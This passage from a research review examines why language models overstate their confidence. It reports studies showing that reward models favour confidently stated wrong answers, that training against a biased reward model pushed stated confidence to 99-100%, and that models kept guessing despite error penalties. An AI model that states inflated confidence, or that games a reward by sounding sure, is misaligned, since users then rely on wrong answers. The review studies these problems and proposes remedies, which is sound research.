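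This lowered the three models' ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244, 0.170 and 0.148 after RLVR to 0.160, 0.129 and 0.106. On content moderation, ECE fell from 0.107–0.122 to 0.071–0.087. Accuracy was usually within a point or two of RLVR's, and the largest loss was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. SFT alone had lower ECE on both datasets, between 0.035 and 0.088. However, it trained the models to answer without reasoning, so no chain of reasoning had already settled the answer when their confidence was measured.

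Some overconfidence is built into the remedy. If a choice is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the loss is smallest when the model gives its choice a probability of

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

For a decision between "Safe" and "Unsafe" that is right 60% of the time, this is 0.8. The excess shrinks as the number of options grows.

Another approach has the model list alternatives before it settles on one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) ext

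ends RLCR so that a single reply contains several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model is given a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood, and it lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences must also add up to no more than 1.

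Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical cases in which several diagnoses could be correct, and compared it with an RLCR model that they sampled three times. Their model scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for the RLCR model, and used less than half as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer was right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for RLCR.

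## Whether answer probabilities and stated confidence tell the same story

The evidence that post-training creates overconfidence comes mostly from answer probabilities, while the evidence that models inherit it from human writing comes mostly from the confidence models state in words or percentages. Both views could be true of the same model, since pretraining could give it well-calibrated probabilities and also a habit of writing "95%" too often. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured answer probabilities and stated confidence in the same models, before and after post-training, so their results show how far the two views conflict.

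### Both measures on the same models

They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) on MMLU. Each was tested in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template. The second setup separates the effect of the changed weights from that of the chat format.

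The answer probabilities of the base models were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.040 and 0.103. Post-training and the chat template together raised the ECE of every model, from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. The average increase was 0.158, with 0.131 from the new weights and 0.027 from the template. Accuracy also rose, so extra mistakes do not explain the change. Huang and colleagues found a much larger role for the template, but they counted errors above a confidence cutoff of 0.95, which many answers can cross after a small shift in confidence.

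Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models about their confidence in three ways. For P(True), they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token for "true". They also asked for a percentage, and for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". With each method, they asked about all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

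| Measure | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Every tuned model did worse than its base model on every measure. For stated percentages, the base models already had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, and their average error was about two-thirds that of the tuned models. For answer probabilities, the base models' average error was little more than a quarter that of the tuned models. Post-training therefore seems to cause most of the error in the answer probabilities, while much of the error in the stated percentages existed before post-training.

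The top row is not directly comparable with the others. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but the tuned Gemma 3 4B's Brier score in that row, 0.416, is too high for that. With the model's accuracy of 58%, a four-option score could not exceed about 0.32 if the probabilities add up to 1. The reported score is almost equal to the model's error rate of 0.419, as expected if only the chosen answer was scored and the model was nearly certain of each choice.

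P(True), the model's probability of calling an answer true, is a fairer comparison with the percentages it writes, because it uses the same four options and separate questions, and its values don't have to add up to 1. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043 on P(True) and 0.521 on written percentages, so only P(True) was informative.

One option in four is right, so a model that wrote 25% for every option would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Llama 3.1 70B was the only base model whose percentages beat that Brier score. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.713 and a Brier score of 0.695, the same scores it would get by writing 96% for every option.

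Asking a model about every option may itself inflate the confidence it states. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (ICLR) attribute overconfidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because someone has proposed it. In their illustration, a model gives 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and also 90% that he was born in 1990. But base models also overstate their confidence in answers they generated themselves, as the one in Damani and colleagues' main experiment did.

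The size of the calibration error still depends heavily on the procedure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, which sorted its own answers to factual questions into confidence classes. In the MMLU test, the tuned version of that model had an ECE of 0.677 with percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the probabilities of all replies from 0% to 100%, corrected each for how likely it would be without the question, and took the reply with the highest corrected value, rather than letting the models write freely. Nobody has checked how much this correction changes the results.

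One paper calls post-training the root cause of the miscalibration, but comparing base models with post-trained ones cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

### When stated confidence was the better measure

Tian and colleagues found the reverse ranking in 2023. They tested five chat models trained with human feedback on about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (school science), and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They compared the models' stated percentages with how often ten sampled answers agreed. The table shows the ECE when each model gave one guess and one percentage. They averaged squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the values can safely be compared only within the table.

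| Model | TriviaQA: samples | TriviaQA: stated | SciQ: samples | SciQ: stated | TruthfulQA: samples | TruthfulQA: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

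Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Asking for four guesses, each with a percentage, helped much more on SciQ, where it cut ChatGPT's error to 0.065 and GPT-4's to 0.056.

Better calibration did not always make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a system would be if it answered only its most confident questions, averaged over all possible cutoffs. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored nearly the same with sample-based confidence (0.869) as with stated confidence (0.879). Switching from samples to stated confidence lowered Claude 1's score from 0.915 to 0.839 and Llama 2's from 0.865 to 0.793, although it improved the ECE of both. On TruthfulQA, the same switch raised GPT-4's score from 0.462 to 0.622.

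These results contradict the measurements from 2026 less directly than they seem to. Tian and colleagues asked models for their confidence only in answers the models had proposed themselves, and compared it with agreement among sampled answers, which reward training tends to inflate. Their study shows that chat models of the time could report more doubt than their samples revealed. But they did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so the study can't show whether RLHF had made those reports better or worse. Other tests from the same year were less favourable. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found an average ECE above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna with prompts that simply requested a percentage.

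### More confidence in one's own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models overstate their confidence partly because they are judging their own answers. They put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence on MMLU was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, an effect they call ownership bias. The difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for percentages and 27 points for phrases.

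The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on grade-school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, with average differences of 8 to 20 points. For GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, the difference on MMLU was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

Chat models also tend to agree with their users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. But the researchers placed the answers there themselves, and three of the four options were always wrong, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers it judged. One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", so part of the effect may come from the word "your".

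Moving the answer to the user's message also improves calibration without any training. It lowered the tuned models' average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases, the latter below the base models' 0.340. Some of this improvement came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. In one cluster of wrong answers, the models gave almost no confidence when the user had supplied the answer and up to 60% when it appeared in their own turn. For percentages, however, the average Brier score after the change was 0.352, still much worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by writing 25% every time. For phrases it was 0.181, but two Qwen3 models with scores near 0.06 lowered that average, and the other four averaged 0.241.

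### Why a model might believe its own words

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had offered an explanation that would fit this effect in a 2024 forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. All the text a model is trained on during pretraining was written by someone else, who often has knowledge the model lacks. If a physics professor writes that a certain numerical method is the state of the art, the rest of the document will probably be consistent with that claim, so a model will predict the text better if it treats the claim as true. The model therefore learns to treat earlier words as evidence about the world.

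When the model generates text, its earlier words are its own guesses, and they contain no such evidence. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, and then reads A in a text by an expert who writes the right answer 95% of the time. Its confidence in A should rise to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 0.97$$

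If the model picks A by sampling at random from its own probabilities, it will write A 60% of the time whether or not A is true, so its confidence should stay at 0.6. If it applies the expert's rule to its own sample, its confidence rises from 60% to 97% without any new information.

On this account, instruction tuning makes the mistake worse because it teaches the model to write as an ideal expert on whatever the user asks. Experts rarely stop mid-explanation to say they were wrong, so the model rarely does either. The account combines both competing views, because it attributes the rule for reading text to pretraining and the role that makes the rule fail to post-training.

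The post reports no experiments, but it predicts that a tuned model will have more confidence in an answer written in its own role than in one from a person asking for help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this two years later. The post also implies that the effect should be weaker in base models, which have not learned the expert's role, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test this.

The post says the argument applies only if nothing in post-training clearly discourages the habit. Examples that discourage it are hard to write. An annotator needs to know only the facts to show the model a right answer, but to show it when to say "I don't know", the annotator also has to find out which questions the model can answer correctly. The post proposes a second round of tuning on the model's own output, with more caution wherever that output was wrong or inconsistent. Wang and colleagues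 developed a similar fine-tuning stage in 2026, with confidence targets based on the model's own right and wrong replies.

Reinforcement learning could also supply the missing signal, because the text it scores is the model's own. A reader replying to the post pointed to a sample of reasoning from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in which o1 began a sentence about the degree of a polynomial, broke off before giving a number, and worked the degree out. Text by a confident expert would rarely contain such a break. One example doesn't show how common this behaviour was, and a model that corrects itself while reasoning may still assign 99% confidence to its final answer.

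### Components that push the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* approached stated confidence from inside the model. The study used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then, in a second turn, gave a confidence between 0 and 99. To trace what raised that number, the researchers needed one quantity they could follow through the network. They took the raw scores $z_c$ that the model gives to the first token of various numbers $c$, just before it writes its confidence, and compared six high numbers with six low ones:

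$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A large $S$ means the model is about to write a high number.

Next they took questions the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases in which $S$ dropped sharply, meaning the model had given high confidence to the wrong answer and much lower confidence to the right one. They scored each connection between two components by multiplying the difference in its signal between the two versions by the average sensitivity of $S$ to that signal over five steps from one version to the other. Connections with high scores contribute most to the inflated confidence.

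Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, reduced $S$ by 74% to 79% on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of factual questions. $S$ measures the internal preference for high numbers, so this doesn't mean that calibration error fell by the same amount. To test the effect on calibration error, the researchers adjusted the ten most important components, which are mostly in the middle and late layers. While the model was reporting its confidence, they subtracted from each component's activity a fraction of the average difference in that activity between the two versions. The table shows the results at the strength that gave the lowest ECE.

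| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

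The paper gives no AUROC, so it does not show directly whether steering made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen was right on 20.3% of the NQOpen questions. If it had stated 20.3% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.203 × 0.797 = 0.162, close to the 0.159 it got with steering. On MMLU, where Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, stating 62.5% every time would have scored 0.234, better than the 0.263 with steering. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from lower confidence on every question.

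The results for Llama on PopQA suggest that strong steering removes useful information. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. This is probably because confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones as well.

A comparison with Platt scaling in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Platt scaling is a standard correction that fits a simple curve to labelled answers and uses it to convert each stated number into a new one. It cut the ECE to 0.016 for Qwen on NQOpen and to 0.008 for Llama on PopQA, both lower than with steering. Because the curve is increasing, it cannot change which answers have higher confidence than others, so none of that improvement was better discrimination. The researchers present steering as a complement to such corrections and as further evidence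 that they had found the right components, and the results are convincing for that purpose.

They also checked what these components respond to by replacing the model's wrong answers. For example, Qwen had given "architect" as the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. They replaced such answers with the truth, another correct name for it ("political leader"), a plausible error ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average $S$ fell by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively. Confidence was high for the answer the model had chosen and fell by about the same amount for any replacement, true or false. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) reached a related conclusion in *ADVICE* by studying models' behaviour. They name the failure to base stated confidence on the answer itself as a main cause of overconfidence.

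In the ownership experiment, answers that researchers planted in a model's turn got higher confidence than the same answers from a user. In these selected cases, though, planted answers got lower confidence than answers the model had produced. Both the role label and the model's actual choice seem to raise confidence.

The test with "priest" and "board game" included only questions where the correct answer had lowered the model's stated confidence. On other questions the correct answer raised it, and the researchers found none of the same components among the top ten behind that increase. So the models have some components that respond to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites similar evidence from small models. Simple classifiers using a model's internal activity distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions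 where its stated confidence was close to chance. These models therefore contain information that could make their stated confidence more accurate, but little of it is reflected in the number they write.

### Following one model through its training

*Wired for Overconfidence* examined only finished chat models. It mentions earlier evidence that RLHF makes stated overconfidence worse, and proposes comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF versions of a model to find out when the components develop. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for answer probabilities, giving the same 22,267 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to the three successive stages of Tülu 3, which starts from that base model. The table counts answers with a probability of at least 0.95.

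| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Near-certain errors increased at every stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) added the most, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added somewhat more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The increase after SFT appears to conflict with the argument that a prediction loss preserves calibration, but that argument concerns the total probability of all wordings of an answer, and Huang and colleagues measured only one wording. The exact counts warrant some caution because the base model made 63 near-certain errors here and 38 in their main comparison.

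An equivalent study of stated confidence would show at which training stage models start to state high confidence. Xia and colleagues already asked the Tülu 3 checkpoints for their confidence, but they used the replies to trace influential training examples. In the new study, researchers would ask all four checkpoints the same questions in the same plain format, with a few solved examples so that the base model could follow it. At each stage they would record answer probabilities and stated percentages, score both for ECE and AUROC, and repeat the search for components that raise $S$. They would also need to use a fixed set of answers, because otherwise each checkpoint would be rating different answers.

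If $S$ were already large in the base model, and removing the same components reduced it by a similar proportion, the mechanism would come from pretraining. If $S$ were small in the base model and rose sharply after SFT, the example answers would be the likely source. A sharp rise only after DPO or RLVR would suggest that the preference data or the reward caused it. Testing that would also require a branch in which the SFT model received extra SFT for as many steps as the others spent on DPO and RLVR. Without this branch, an effect of the reward would look the same as an effect of longer training.

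## Whether human raters and test scores reward admitting doubt

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound sure only if sounding sure earns a higher reward. In practice, the rewards depend on people who compare answers and on tests that mark answers right or wrong. Raters tend to mark down hedged answers, and most tests give no points for "I don't know". Both discourage a model from admitting doubt, but in different ways, so fixing one may not help with the other.

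### How people react to a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, 284 MMLU questions with 49 different instructions. With the ordinary test prompt, only 5% of answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. Prompts that asked for such phrases raised this to 65%, and six of the nine models then expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt and 25% for random guessing.

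The researchers tested how people read these phrases by asking 25 participants about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after openings like "I'm certain it's", and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after phrases of doubt. They also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is", so a model that never hedges sounds certain even when it doesn't say it is.

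Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In one group, Marvin's phrases matched its accuracy, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In a second group, Marvin expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Those participants chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the phrases were reliable by then. In the third, Marvin's early mistakes were to express doubt about right answers, and participants recovered to choose correctly in 98% of the later rounds. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants as likely spammers, so the absolute scores are probably too high, but the groups differed widely.

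In a bigger and more realistic experiment, people reacted much less to displayed confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most of the exchanges displayed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the reply. On a five-point scale, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The kind of display made no clear difference to this gap. The effect may have been smaller because these participants could read the whole answer, while Marvin's users had only the phrase to judge by.

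The participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues recommend cautious displays partly because confident errors reduce trust more. But the extra loss is about as large as the boost that high confidence had given to an answer's perceived accuracy, so people may only have been undoing that boost. A developer whose chatbot shows too much confidence loses little by it, and only when users find out that an answer was wrong.

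In a survey of 1,000 users by the same researchers, however, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants did not perceive a system's definite answers as more confident when it sometimes refused to answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system displayed high certainty.

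### What raters choose

Preference training rewards the kinds of answers that raters pick. Zhou and colleagues examined four sets of comparisons that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. The raters mildly disliked doubt but showed no preference for emphatic certainty. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a phrase of certainty.

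The reward model trained on these comparisons penalized doubt much more strongly. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, replies with phrases of certainty 0.82, and replies with phrases of doubt −1.86. Training on such scores should produce plain replies, which is what Zhou and colleagues found in released models. They also prompted three versions of GPT-3 for phrases of certainty or doubt. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced more doubt than certainty, while the version with RLHF produced more certainty than doubt.

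A mild bias in the data can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 54% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the plain version an advantage of $\ln(0.54/0.46) \approx 0.16$. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a plain answer by

$$e^{0.16/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge 17% of them with $\beta = 0.1$ and 4% with $\beta = 0.05$.

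However, the raters may have rejected hedged texts more often because those texts were less accurate, as the hedged answers from the nine models were, rather than because of the hedging itself. From such choices, a reward model that cannot tell whether an answer is right could still learn to treat a hedge as a sign of a bad answer. Zhou and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the texts in the four datasets, so their counts cannot rule out this explanation.

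### Identical answers with random confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed differences in quality by comparing each answer with itself at high and low stated confidence. They used response pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that marks one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. They put a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10 before the prompt and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

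The reward models they tested generally gave the higher score to the copy with the higher confidence number, for both chosen and rejected responses. When the researchers attached high confidence to the rejected response and low confidence to the chosen one, the models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without the numbers. A model in training could therefore raise its reward by stating higher confidence, whatever its answer.

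However, preference data rarely contain confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out. The reward models had therefore rarely been trained on this format, and they may have treated "9" as a high grade for the answer rather than a statement of confidence. Tests with ordinary hedges give similar results, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. Hedging the right answer also cut the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

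Fein and colleagues describe the order that a capable reward model should follow, from best to worst: a right answer stated directly, a right answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated directly. This order leaves room for honest doubt. Let $a$ be the reward a right answer loses when the model hedges it, and $b$ the reward a wrong answer gains. If the answer is right with probability $p$, hedging pays when

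$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose hedging loses a model $a$ points of reward when its answer is right and gains it $b$ points when its answer is wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 50% sure. In the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, $b$ was usually negative. When it is, hedging lowers the reward for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model can't earn more by hedging only on doubtful answers.

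### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. Both change PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on the pairs with random confidence scores. Let $y_c$ be a chosen response, $y_r$ a rejected one, $h$ a high confidence score and $l$ a low one. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss is

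$$-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

It teaches the reward model $R$ to favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. The training program removes the confidence statement, obtains the score $\hat r$ for the bare answer, and compares it with a running average $\Delta r$ of earlier scores. With stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

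$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 0. An answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. For an answer that scores −1, the rewards are −1.8 and −0.2.

Neither repair is a proper scoring rule. In the PPO-C formula, the reward changes linearly with $s$, so the best confidence is 1 if the model expects an above-average score and 0 if it expects a below-average one, never a value in between such as 0.6. The PPO-M loss uses only high and low confidence scores, and it rewards high confidence whenever a response is more likely to be chosen than rejected. Both also tie confidence to preference instead of truth. If two responses are wrong and raters prefer one of them, PPO-M teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred one.

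The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence when the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning.

| Model and test | SFT only | Standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Llama3-8B, professional subjects from MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
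| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Mistral-7B, professional subjects from MMLU | 0.413 | 0.430 | 0.372 | 0.369 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.816 |

Both repairs lowered the error in every row, and accuracy mostly stayed within two or three points of standard PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after standard PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. But the AUROC of the repaired models on direct answers was never much above 0.6 and was often lower than after standard PPO, so most of the gain came from stating lower confidence in general. When Llama3-8B answered GSM8K problems without written reasoning, it got only about 10% right, and after PPO-C it still stated about 91% confidence on average.

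The results also complicate the claim that RLHF causes the overconfidence. Judging from their accuracy and ECE, the SFT models already stated between 87% and 100% confidence on the six test sets, and standard PPO added less than two percentage points on each. Standard PPO's prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model, which prefers high numbers, had almost no confidence scores to reward.

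Leng and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward model's bias could affect stated confidence during training. They added requests for confidence to some of the PPO prompts and kept the unrepaired reward model. Llama3-8B's stated confidence rose to 99% or 100% on all six datasets, and its AUROC on SciQ dropped to 0.50, from 0.65 after standard PPO. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a biased reward model can create stated overconfidence. The same change raised stated confidence by at most about 1.5 points for Mistral-7B, which had a different reward model.

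An extension to direct preference optimization (DPO), which adds the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss, improved discrimination more. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it lowered the ECE of a Mistral-7B DPO model from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same responses gave an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.60, so most of the gain came from the confidence pairs.

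Fein and colleagues repair the reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activity over hedged answers, subtract the average over direct ones, and scale the difference to a direction $v$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activity $x$ behind each score:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(v^\top x)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, all five reward models penalized hedges less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and scored hedged answers higher on the rest. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

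A similar correction for labels of low, medium and high confidence was harder to tune. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation between the model's favoured confidence label and whether its answer was right from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same correction strength cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so they have not shown that a model trained on them would hedge in the right places.

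### What tests pay for "I don't know"

Benchmarks also discourage models from admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones, including GPQA, SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers compare their models on such tests, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same scoring as its reward. Kalai and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

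Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect to score 70. A model that guesses therefore ranks higher, although it gives its users about 30 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to score benchmarks in the same way as the exam that Tan and colleagues related to calibration rewards. A correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The instructions would state $t$, the confidence above which a model should answer. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. In the example with 100 questions, the model that admits doubt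 still scores 60, while the model that guesses can expect 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Several human exams have penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to build such penalties into the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. The instructions should also state how confident a model needs to be before answering. Without that threshold, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different penalty, and nobody can say which the test should favour.

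This scheme rewards abstaining, which is only one way of admitting doubt. Right-or-wrong marking does not penalise a hedge, so it can explain why models guess, but not why the guesses sound so sure. The preferences of raters and reward models explain that better. The penalty also would not teach degrees of confidence, because at $t = 0.75$ a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete.

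### Objections to penalising errors

A practical objection is that models ignore the penalty when told about it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining would score 0. These models have since been superseded, but the result shows that new test instructions alone need not change behaviour, so the penalty would have to influence training.

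Mohamadi and colleagues then used the proposed test score as a training reward. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error earns $-\lambda$, where $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different values of $\lambda$ on difficult mathematics problems. The last column of the table scores their results with the test penalty of 3.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points per 100 questions with a penalty of 3 |
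|---|---|---|---|---|
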